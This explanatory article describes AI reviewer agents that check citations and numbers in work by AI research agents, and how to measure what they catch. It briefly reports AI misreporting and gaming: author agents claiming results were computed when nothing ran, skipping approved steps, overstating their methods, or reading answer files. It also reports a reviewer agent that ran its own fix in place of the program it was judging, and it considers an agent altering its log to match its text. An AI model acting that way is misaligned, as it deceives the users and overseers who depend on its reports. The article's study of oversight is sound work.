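# AI reviewer agents that check citations and calculations before human review: what they catch, what they miss and how to evaluate them

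## What a reviewer agent is and what it is asked to check

A reviewer agent is an AI agent that checks research, usually done by another AI agent, and reports problems before a human reviews it. By the end of 2026, several AI research assistants offered one, including products from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A reviewer agent typically looks for citations that do not support the sentences citing them, and numbers that do not match the underlying data.

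Suppose a hospital asks a research assistant whether a new discharge procedure has shortened patients' stays. The assistant runs an analysis and writes that the median stay is now 4.2 days. It adds that shorter stays do not lead to more readmissions, and cites an earlier paper for this. But its own output file gives a median of 4.7 days, and the cited paper reports that readmissions went up. A reviewer agent with access to the file would compare it with the sentence and report the mismatch. It would also retrieve the paper, locate the result on readmissions and report that this result contradicts the assistant's claim. Each of these reports is a *finding*, which describes one problem and gives the claim concerned and the evidence against it.

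A *language model* is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose and code and answer questions. An *agent* is a language model inside software that lets it act: it can search a database, open files or run code, and use the results to choose its next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, counts a system as an agent only if the system, and not a human, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research. This excludes a chatbot that a person steers prompt by prompt. The *author agent* is the agent that did the research or wrote the text, like the hospital's assistant above. The *reviewer agent* checks what the author agent produced, and can check a person's draft in the same way.

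### Three products

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Science, an app in which an agent analyses data, reads literature and drafts manuscripts. It includes a reviewer agent that flags incorrect citations, untraceable numbers, and figures that do not match the code behind them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). According to *The reviewer*, in Anthropic's product manual, this agent compares the claims in the author agent's recent responses with the plan the user approved, the saved files and the *execution record*, which is the saved log of the code, commands and outputs that produced a result. The next section describes this comparison step by step.

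Google DeepMind released Citation Checker on 1 December 2026 as a "skill" for Google Antigravity, Google's platform for working with AI agents. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task. Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, introduced it alongside Dataset Curator, a skill for assembling datasets from the literature. Citation Checker tests whether cited papers support the claims made about them, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction*.

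Biomni, a biomedical research assistant from the company Phylo, has a feature called Scientific Review that lets the user ask a separate reviewer agent to examine a finished answer. Phylo says the agent checks for scientific errors, unsupported claims, incorrect use of data, missing limitations and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. This is the widest stated remit of the three, but also the vaguest, because "scientific errors" could cover almost anything. Phylo also offers an automatic mode, which it labels experimental and leaves off by default.

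### Five questions to put to a claim

All three products "check" research, and they do rather different things under that word. It is easier to compare them by the questions they try to settle:

1. Does the text match the record? (a *record check*)
2. Does the cited work exist, with the stated title, authors, date and identifier? (an *existence check*)
3. Does the cited work support the sentence that cites it? (a *support check*)
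4. Is the number right? (a *recomputation*, from the data or from other reported numbers)
5. Did the method suit the question?

Most reviewer agents attempt some of the first four. Many leave the fifth alone.

The record check catches the mismatch between 4.2 and 4.7. It also catches cruder faults, such as when the author agent reports a result as computed although no code ran, or skips a step of the approved plan. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, found similar faults when they audited 75 papers that AI research systems had written about computer-systems problems. Some of the papers described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the submitted code was a simple fixed rule.

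A reviewer agent can check a manuscript against the record of the work only if it has that record. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. (A seed is the starting value of a random number generator; using the same seed again produces the same "random" choices.) A reviewer agent built into the author agent's own workspace, as in Claude Science, can read the log, but one that receives a finished manuscript from elsewhere often has no record to compare the text with.

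An existence check is the most mechanical of the five because it mostly involves looking up a reference in a database. In the audit by Meng and Pfister, up to 21% of the references from the systems they compared pointed to papers that do not exist. Their own system, which takes every reference from a database instead of from the model's memory, had none. Fabrication may be declining elsewhere too. Turner (2026), who wrote and published an independent citation-checking skill, observes in *Agent Skill* that language models fabricate references far less than they used to. The remaining errors are subtler, and people make them too. Turner had cited a 2009 paper by Vicens and Bourne instead of the correct 2007 paper by the same two authors, an error that a lookup would miss because both papers exist.

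A support check, which tests whether a source backs the claim attributed to it, can catch errors that an existence check misses. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had co-written. The summary said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative and looked at poems that people had written in community workshops on environmental change. It did not examine memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary also gave the publication year as 2019 instead of 2018. An existence check might have caught the wrong year, but it would have missed the invented result because the paper and its authors are real.

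Recomputation is easy to confuse with the record check, but it can catch errors in the output file itself. In the hospital example, the database might store a missing discharge date as a stay of zero days. If the author agent's script kept those rows, the 4.7 in the output file would be too low, and the true median might be 5.1. A record check would correct the text from 4.2 to 4.7 and then pass it, and rerunning the script would give 4.7 again. Getting 5.1 requires a fresh calculation from the data that handles the missing values properly.

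The launch announcement for Claude Science describes a reviewer agent that "checks citations and calculations", but according to the manual, the reviewer does not re-run analyses. Its check on a calculation is therefore a record check, which tests whether the number in the text is the number that the code produced. Meng and Pfister do re-run the submitted code, which exposes a score that the code cannot reproduce but would not expose the zero-day rows.

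Even if every number and citation is correct, a report can still mislead. The hospital wanted to know about stays because it is deciding how many beds to keep. That depends on total bed-days, which is the number of patients times the *mean* stay, and the median can fall when the mean rises. For example, suppose five patients stayed 3, 5, 5, 6 and 6 days before the change, and five similar patients stayed 2, 3, 4, 6 and 30 days after it. The median fell from 5 to 4, but total bed-days rose from 25 to 45. A report that the procedure cut the median stay would pass the first four checks but mislead the hospital about how many beds it needs.

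Anthropic says that its reviewer can flag a conclusion that does not follow from the method used, but does not judge whether that method was right for the research question. Users who want that judgment can add their own criteria or set up another specialist agent. Biomni's Scientific Review is at least intended to come closer, since one follow-up request that Phylo suggests is to address the review's concerns about the control group and rerun the analysis. The gap is important because a finished manuscript can have faults in its method without containing a false sentence or a wrong number. Two that Ding and colleagues list are a weak baseline (a comparison too easy to beat) and a result that somebody picked after the fact from many attempts.

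Even a thorough checker can skip one of the five questions. Meng and Pfister's audit, which scores papers after they are written, re-runs the code to verify scores, looks up the references, compares the described method with the code, and inspects the code for cheating, such as reading the answer file. None of these four checks tests whether a real cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, although their system for writing papers does check each claim against its declared source. Citation Checker, by contrast, mainly checks whether cited papers support the claims that cite them. A reader can therefore infer little from one tool's pass about what the other would have found.

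### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a draft contains 180 claims with citations, and in 20 of them the source does not support the claim. The *base rate*, the share of checked items that contain errors, is then one in nine. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported an analysis in which about one in nine claims in those summaries lacked support in the cited source. Research assistants may do better or worse. The reviewer agent's results in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

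| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agent reports a finding | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Reviewer agent reports nothing | 5 | 152 | 157 |
| Total | 20 | 160 | 180 |

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker reports, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of its findings that are real errors, here 15 of 23, or about 65%. The other eight findings are *false alarms*. They are 35% of the findings but only 5% of the correct claims, so a "false alarm rate" is hard to interpret without knowing what the author divided by.

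Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same reviewer agent checks a much cleaner text, with 20 errors among 1,800 claims. At the same detection and false alarm rates, it catches 15 errors and wrongly flags 89 correct claims (5% of 1,780). A person now has to sort through 104 findings to reach the 15 errors. Precision drops from 65% to 14% because the author agent made fewer errors, even though the reviewer agent is no worse than before. A test full of errors can therefore show far higher precision than a user will see on good drafts.

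Recall is also harder to measure than precision. An expert can measure precision by judging only the 23 findings, but measuring recall requires knowing about the five errors that the reviewer agent did not report. That means either reading all 180 claims closely or using a text whose errors are known in advance.

### Why check before a person reads

Having an agent check text before a human does is useful mostly because of the volume of text to review. Anthropic gives the example of Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, who used Claude Science to build a system for writing long literature reviews. One agent writes, and a separate reviewer agent evaluates the text for accuracy and faithful citation. Such a review could previously take Lecoq's team up to two years. He now has about ten, many longer than 100 pages.

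Without reviewer agents, a person would have to check all ten reviews. If each review cites 300 works (a guess, and probably a low one for that length), the ten contain 3,000 citations. Illingworth estimates that asking for a claim's original source takes about two minutes. At that pace, one pass through the citations takes 100 hours, not including time to check the numbers or judge the quality of the reviews. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors remained after the reviewer agents finished, so the example is evidence about output, not accuracy. Lecoq's team is still refining its reviewer agents with domain experts.

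Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR receive thousands of submissions, and the number of capable reviewers has not grown to match. Publishers have started to look for help. Springer Nature is testing an AI review tool with Google DeepMind to check the integrity of research, according to LaLIST's *Springer Nature et Google DeepMind s’associent pour améliorer l’expérience des évaluateurs scientifiques* (2026). If software can remove wrong identifiers and mistyped medians, the few available experts can spend their time on the method, where they are hardest to replace.

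Readers may trust the "checked" label for more than the checks covered, and the vendors warn against this. Anthropic's *Claude Science*, the product's overview page, cautions that the reviewer reduces errors without eliminating them and tells users to verify results before relying on them. Phylo calls its review "a critique, not a certification". For important work, it wants a person to inspect the data, open the cited sources, confirm the statistical assumptions, reproduce the key calculations independently and have a qualified human review the conclusions. This advice is sound, but it leaves people with much of the work the reviewer agent was meant to save them, and a busy reader with a clean report may be tempted to skip that work.

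Illingworth says that a precise number, like the invented 27%, can make readers think somebody has already verified the sentence. A report with no findings can give the same impression about a whole document. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without checking enough oneself. If a careful reader who would have caught 16 of the 20 errors in the table above relies on the reviewer agent instead, five errors remain in the draft rather than four.

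## How a reviewer agent works, from claim to finding

A report with no findings can mean that the reviewer agent checked every claim and found it sound, or that it didn't have the file that would have exposed an error. To tell which, a reader has to know what material the agent had and what it did with each sentence.

### What the reviewer agent reads

The reviewer agent in Claude Science checks the author agent's responses against the approved plan, the execution record and the saved files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, each saved file comes with the code that produced it, the software environment and the conversation that led to it. This lets a reviewer agent trace a number in a chart back to a line of code.

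Reviews start automatically after the author agent's responses and at intervals during long work, and the user can also request one. Anthropic turns automatic review on by default in its Max, Team and Enterprise plans but not in its Pro plan. If a Pro session has no findings, the reviewer may not have run.

A record check relies on the record being true, so *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) assumes that the system collects its observations of each run through a path that the author agent cannot rewrite. Otherwise, the author agent could change the log to match the text.

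An accurate record can still mislead if it is incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose search tools worked correctly but printed incomplete descriptions of what they had done. Some descriptions left out the cap on the number of results. An agent that sees 20 records and no mention of a cap may write that the archive holds 20 records, and a verifier that reads the same printout has no basis for rejecting the claim. When Jeffries restored the missing details, unsupported claims fell substantially for three of the four types of failure.

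### Splitting the text into claims

The sentence "Median stay fell to 4.2 days without an increase in readmissions" contains two claims that need different evidence. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer in which a language model lists every claim that can be verified separately, splitting a statement if its parts need different evidence. The software then checks that the passage given as the source of each claim appears in the paper, which guards against claims the model made up.

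Agency Enterprise's *ai-reviewer*, an open-source tool, works sentence by sentence. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It fell to 4.2 days" would become "The median stay after the new discharge procedure was 4.2 days". The tool then decides whether the claim needs outside support or is common knowledge. It matches citations to claims by proximity, so a citation far from its claim can be matched to the wrong one.

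Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because a claim that the model fails to extract is never checked and doesn't appear in the findings. On 60 papers with full lists of claims, FactReview's extraction had an F1 score of 84.3%, so even a good system misses or invents a fair number of claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are.

In a long paper, some errors may be visible only when two distant passages are compared. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAIReview, which reads each passage together with its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. Using GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview caught 71.6% of planted errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model read the whole paper at once. The gain was especially large for faulty reasoning, where detection rose from 36.8%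 to 68.4%.

Dividing up the work does not help by itself, though. Another system in the same test, "coarse", assigns parallel agents to the sections of a paper and then filters their comments. With Grok-4.1-Fast, it caught 12.8% of the errors, while a single plain prompt to that model caught 31.4%.

### From claim to verdict

The reviewer agent then checks each claim according to its type. It looks up references in a database, reads cited papers to check statements about them, and compares numbers with files or recalculates them. FactReview has separate agents for literature, derivations, code and experimental design. If a claim can only be checked by running code, another agent runs the paper's own code after the user approves the plan and its estimated cost. The output counts as evidence only if the dataset, metric and model match those in the claim.

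Some comparisons need no language model. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the verifier rejects any claim that lacks a pointer to its source, then runs a mechanical check if it can. A pass counts only if the claim states exactly what the check tested. A language model judges the remaining claims. A script can confirm that the output file contains 4.7, but not that the new procedure *caused* shorter stays.

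FactReview gives each claim one of four labels. "Supported" means that the evidence is sufficient. "Questioned" means that the claim has a problem the authors might reasonably explain, and "Flawed" means that no reasonable explanation would resolve the problem. "Unverified" means that there is too little evidence to decide. A language model assesses the evidence, and a program then assigns the label by fixed rules. The "Unverified" label distinguishes unchecked claims from sound ones, which look the same in a report that lists only problems.

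Not every doubt is worth reporting, either. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI tuned the reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, by weighing what a finding is worth against what it costs. By their formula, a finding is worth reporting if

$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0$$

where $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ is the cost that a correct finding saves, $V$ is the cost of having a person verify it, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a real error would cost 30 minutes later, verification takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does another 5 minutes' worth of damage. The reviewer agent should then report anything with more than a 29% chance of being right. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because people bypass a noisy tool.

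### One wrong number, followed to its correction

Suppose the hospital's research assistant is Claude Science. The details are invented, but the steps follow Anthropic's manual. The author agent first computes the median stay from a file that lacks the December discharges, and gets 4.2 days. It notices the gap, loads the full file and reruns the script, which saves a summary table with a median of 4.7. But when it writes the report, it uses the old figure of 4.2 from earlier in the session. Research agents often make this mistake, according to *VeriLoop* (2026), which presents a checker for their reports.

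The reviewer agent checks the claim that the median is 4.2 against the summary table, which lists 4.7. Rounding cannot explain the difference. The execution record contains 4.2, so an agent that only searched the record for that number would pass the claim. The agent has to work out which run the claim describes and see that the run that produced 4.2 used the incomplete file.

A card then appears in the conversation with the claim, the evidence and a link into the transcript. The author agent reads the finding and either corrects the work or replies that the finding is mistaken and says why. Here it should change 4.2 to 4.7 and update anything it derived from 4.2. If the median before the new procedure was 5.3 days, the reported fall of 1.1 days becomes 0.6. If the agent leaves a 1.1 uncorrected, the next automatic review may catch it.

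The author agent might also dispute the finding. If the sentence was about planned admissions only, and their median is 4.2, the finding is a false alarm and the sentence needs to be clearer. Anthropic's manual describes no third party that settles such disputes. The author agent in effect decides whether objections to its own work are valid, unless the user opens the card and reads the reviewer agent's reasoning. In Biomni the user decides what to do with the findings, and Phylo's *Scientific Review* suggests asking which of them change the conclusion and which affect only the presentation. *VeriLoop* is stricter because a failed check blocks delivery of the report, and overriding it requires a written reason.

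OpenAI reports that its reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, and that 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. Comments on human-written changes did so 53% of the time. These rates are at best a rough guide to quality, since an author can accept a wrong comment or ignore a right one.

Anthropic's manual gives six examples of what the Claude Science reviewer checks, and notes that the list is incomplete.

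| Problem | What the reviewer agent has to compare | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| A result reported as computed when nothing ran | The sentence and the execution record | Record check |
| A value that contradicts the file it came from | The sentence and the saved file | Record check |
| An approved step that the author agent did not complete | The plan and the execution record | Record check |
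| An identifier (DOI) that leads to a different article | The reference and the article | Existence check |
| A citation that does not support its claim | The sentence and the cited work | Support check |
| A conclusion that the method does not support | The conclusion and the method that ran | Judgment by the model |

None of these involves rerunning the analysis or judging the choice of method. Criteria that users add apply to every review and cannot weaken the built-in checks. The manual gives no error rates, so a user cannot tell from it how often the reviewer agent would catch the 4.2.

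### Fresh or shared context

A reviewer agent can work inside the author agent's conversation or start in a new one. A new one seems better because a model may keep producing arguments for a result it has just reached, though there is less evidence for this than one might expect.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each. When the same model reviewed them, it achieved an F1 score of 28.6% in a new session with only the finished text and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first version of the paper had reported that the new session did clearly better, but this advantage disappeared once Song averaged all the runs and excluded one whose records were in doubt.

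One result that did hold up is that a second review in the original conversation scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new session. Asking the same model to review again with its first review still in the conversation mostly added wrong findings. The study is small and all its texts are in Korean. Its scoring also counted real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms, which lowers every score.

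A new session should still include the execution record. Song's reviewer agent saw only the finished text, so it could not have caught the hospital's 4.2.

### Tools and code execution

There is better evidence that access to files and tools helps. Trębacz and colleagues compared GPT-5 given little more than the changed lines of code with GPT-5 given the whole repository and permission to run code. With the extra access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Their text doesn't give the size of the improvement. They also added both kinds of access at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

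Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted errors in recent papers and gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same long instructions with and without tools. On astrophysics papers, tools raised detection from 53.3% to 61.0%. The gains came from errors that a script can check. Detection rose from 55.0% to 71.4% for mathematical errors and from 79.1% to 91.1% for numerical errors. On machine-learning papers, which contain fewer statements that a script can check, tools made no significant difference.

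An agent may also leave its tools unused. When the researchers replaced the long instructions with a one-sentence request for a referee report, the agent wrote no scripts and caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, while the bare model caught 36.7% with the same request. Even with the long instructions, the agent never fetched a cited paper, although it could have.

The same researchers built a reviewer called Skepthical that must fetch the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, against 26.7% for the agent that could choose whether to fetch them. In machine learning it had no advantage (53.3% against 60.0%, not a significant difference), perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature.

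When a reviewer agent can run code, it may appear to have tested a program that it never ran. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 157 buggy programs and 143 correct ones. It accepted none of the buggy programs, but it rejected 26 of the correct ones, or 18%. According to the logs, it ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the program as given only once.

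### Shared blind spots

An author agent and a reviewer agent can fail on the same claim. Suppose that the author agent gets 10% of claims wrong, and that the reviewer agent would overlook an error in 25% of claims. If these failures were independent, both would occur on 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% of claims. But a claim that trips up one model often trips up another, and then the chance of a double failure is higher:

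$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_R + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}\sqrt{p_R(1-p_R)}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_R$ are the two failure rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. The correlation is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they tend to occur on the same claims.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to pairs of models that judge the same statements. They found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Those values come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. For the models' written answers, the overall average was 0.25. Putting the two family values into the example gives:

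| Correlation | Undetected errors per 1,000 claims | Share of the author agent's 100 errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 | 75% |
| 0.26 | 59 | 41% |
| 0.36 | 72 | 28% |

A reviewer agent that catches 75% of errors scattered at random might catch only 28% of the errors that this particular author agent makes.

A weaker model would cancel the benefit that a reviewer agent from another company seems to have in the table. If the outside model overlooks errors in 35% of claims instead of 25%, the undetected errors rise from 59 back to 72. Gorbett and colleagues saw little benefit from mixing model families in their own data. With the same probes, two models from one family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families.

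Author and reviewer agents often run on the same model. OpenAI says this is true of Codex. In its tests, the reviewer found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex-written code. A shared blind spot could explain this difference, though the two sets of code may also differ in other ways. Claude Science runs on Claude models, so its author and reviewer agents presumably belong to the same model family.

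Models also tend to make the same errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

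*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct test for reviewing, using the same 30 texts that Claude wrote. One new-session review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second such review by Claude raised the total to 64, while one by GPT-5.4 raised it to 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. Roughly 9% of the outside models' false alarms stemmed from gaps in their training, and most of these claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

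For some checks, an ordinary script is the most independent reviewer. *VeriLoop* first uses a script to compare a report with the raw logs, then has a separate model read the files, which nobody can change by that point. A script that compares a 4.2 in the report with a 4.7 in the table does not share a language model's blind spots, but whoever wrote it may have pointed it at the wrong file.

### Votes and pooled findings

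Several reviewer agents might catch what one misses, but the benefit depends heavily on how the system combines them. Majority votes do poorly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

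$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

More judges would add little, since the value cannot exceed $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all missed the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, more than twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on only 17 problems.

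*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even worse result for voting. A vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

Unlike a voter, a reviewer agent can show its evidence. If one of five reviewer agents notices that the table has 4.7, the other four don't need to agree. A system can therefore pool all the findings and let someone check them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and the general-purpose models together caught 91. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar gain, from 71.6% with the best model to 83.3% with six.

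It is less clear whether repeated reviews by one model help. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors. But *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that contradiction detection improved most with the second review and was still improving at the sixth.

Pooling findings also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The best single system made 512 comments on the ten papers. A simpler set-up may do nearly as well. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical, which uses models from three companies, caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors. GPT-5.5 on its own, with concise instructions, caught 68.9%, which was not significantly worse.

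Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A reviewer agent that works through the claims in a text has nothing to check where a claim is missing. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) describes a separate check for omissions, which starts from what the next research step will need and looks for information that the author agent never supplied.

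## Checking that a cited work exists

A language model can cite a paper that doesn't exist, giving it a plausible title, the names of real researchers and a well-formed identifier. An existence check searches databases of published work for the paper and compares the reference with any record it finds. This check is mechanical but still often goes wrong. In one 2026 comparison, the two tools that caught nearly all the bad references also flagged about half of the good ones.

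### From reference to verdict

The software first splits the reference into title, authors, year, journal and identifier, often a DOI, which is a permanent code that leads to a publication's web page. Splitting is hard because reference styles differ and PDF files break words across lines. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn describe Hallucinator, a tool they built to screen conference submissions. They found no PDF reader that extracted references reliably, so they wrote their own rules for 20 reference formats.

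Next, the software searches for the work. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register DOIs, PubMed covers biomedicine, and arXiv holds preprints (papers posted before peer review). OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar gather records from many sources. No database is complete, so many tools search several. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool of the same name. The tool first retrieves the three closest Crossref records, and searches Semantic Scholar if there are none. If the best candidate scores below 70 out of 100 or differs from the reference in some detail, the tool searches both Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists.

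To compare two titles $a$ and $b$, CheckIfExist removes spaces, punctuation and capitals and then calculates

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where $\text{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the titles.

A title check with a similarity threshold of 0.9 can pass an invented paper and flag a real one. Suppose the hospital's research assistant invents a paper called "Early discharge and readmission in older women", and a database lists a real one called "Early discharge and readmission in older men". The titles differ by two letters out of 40, so their similarity is 0.95 and the invented paper passes. Now suppose the assistant correctly cites "Early discharge and readmission in older men: a cohort study", but the database stores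 only the main title. Twelve of 50 letters are missing, so the similarity is 0.76 and the check flags the real paper.

Comparing authors helps detect invented papers. When a title matches well but the authors do not, CheckIfExist subtracts half the difference between 100 and the author score. If only one of the four authors matches, the invented paper's score drops from 95 to 57.5, before further deductions.

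### A DOI that leads to another article

Suppose a citation gives the correct title, authors and year for a real paper on older men, but the DOI belongs to an article on orthodontics. A tool that only checks whether the DOI link opens will pass the reference, and so will one that only searches for the title. To catch the error, the software has to retrieve the record behind the DOI and compare its title with the cited one.

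The agent should then report that the paper is real but the DOI is wrong, and give the correct DOI from the title search. If the title search had found nothing, the same mismatch would suggest a fabricated reference with another work's DOI.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that one model paired the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the PubMed identifier of an orthodontics paper.

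### A real book that the databases do not list

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that runs offline, so reviewers do not have to upload confidential manuscripts. By default, the tool compares titles with those in arXiv, DBLP (computer science) and the ACL Anthology (computational linguistics). The paper illustrates how the tool works with references that include *Intention*, a philosophy book by G. E. M. Anscombe from Harvard University Press.

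The book is real, but none of the three databases is a good place to look for philosophy books, so the tool would probably find no match and flag the reference. It could also pass the reference by mistakenly matching the book to a computing paper with almost the same title. A paper called "Intentions", for example, would differ by one letter in ten, which gives a similarity of exactly 0.9.

A library catalogue search would show within seconds whether the work exists. Until someone runs that search, the accurate verdict is "not found in these three databases", which is a much weaker claim than "fabricated".

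Old papers, technical reports, datasets and work from law or the social sciences are often missing from these databases. A database can also be temporarily unavailable, as OpenAlex was when Stringhini and Blackburn ran their tool on the day of one deadline. Some checkers score a reference zero if the database is too busy to respond, which makes a real paper look invented.

A plain search fails to find some genuine references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four archives, and their first search left 4.9% unmatched. Removing non-academic sources, such as news articles, cut this to 2.33%, and repairing badly parsed titles cut it to 1.54%. They estimated that models had fabricated a far lower share in most of the archives, such as 0.39% on arXiv in August 2025.

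Databases can also contain fabricated works. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that lead to no publication and are listed only because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a reference if several papers in Google Scholar cite the same title, so it would also accept a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied.

### Moving the threshold

The reference checker on AtomGPT, a website of AI tools for science, combines three similarity scores, each from 0 to 100:

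$$S = 0.60\,s_{\text{title}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{authors}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{journal}}$$

It labels a reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. The table applies the formula to the two invented examples above, assuming that the real reference abbreviates the journal's name, which lowers the journal score, and that the fabricated one names a real journal and one real author out of four.

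| Reference | Title | Authors | Journal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, cited with its subtitle | 76 | 100 | 20 | 73.6 |
| Fabricated paper | 95 | 25 | 100 | 78.3 |

If the tool flags only references that score below 60, it misses the fabrication. Raising the threshold to 80 catches the fabrication but also flags the real paper. Any threshold that catches the fabrication will have this problem, because the real paper scores lower.

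*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured one side of this trade-off. It tested its checker on 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The checker scored 66 of them below 60 and another 28 between 60 and 80, so raising the threshold from 60 to 80 raises recall from 66% to 94%. The test contained no real references, so it can't show how many more false alarms the higher threshold would cause, and a tool that flagged everything would have reached 100% recall.

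The test also showed that the weights are poorly chosen. The fabricated references had an average title score of 62 but an average author score of only 8, so the author score is better at detecting fabrications. Yet the title score counts for more than twice as much. When the checker cannot read the authors, it uses the title score instead, which is how two of the six fabrications were wrongly marked "verified". Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight, or refusing to verify a reference whose authors do not match.

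Relying on author lists also causes false alarms. When Stringhini and Blackburn ran Hallucinator on 50 of the same NeurIPS papers, it flagged 172 of 2,649 references. They confirmed 107 as fabricated, including real papers with invented author lists, for a precision of 62%. Of the 65 false alarms, 32 came from parsing errors, 23 from mismatched author lists and only 10 from gaps in the databases. Some author mismatches occurred because Crossref returned an empty author list, and others because a report credited a company instead of individuals.

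### How the tools compare

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. They tested the three tools above, as well as HalRef, which is designed for papers in the format of computational linguistics conferences, and RefChecker, which follows up doubtful references with a web search.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
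|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At these rates, RefChecker would raise about 25 false alarms on a list of 50 correct references. But the test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document. The bad references included ones with wrong venues or broken DOIs as well as invented papers, so HalluCiteChecker, which looks only for missing titles, was at a disadvantage.

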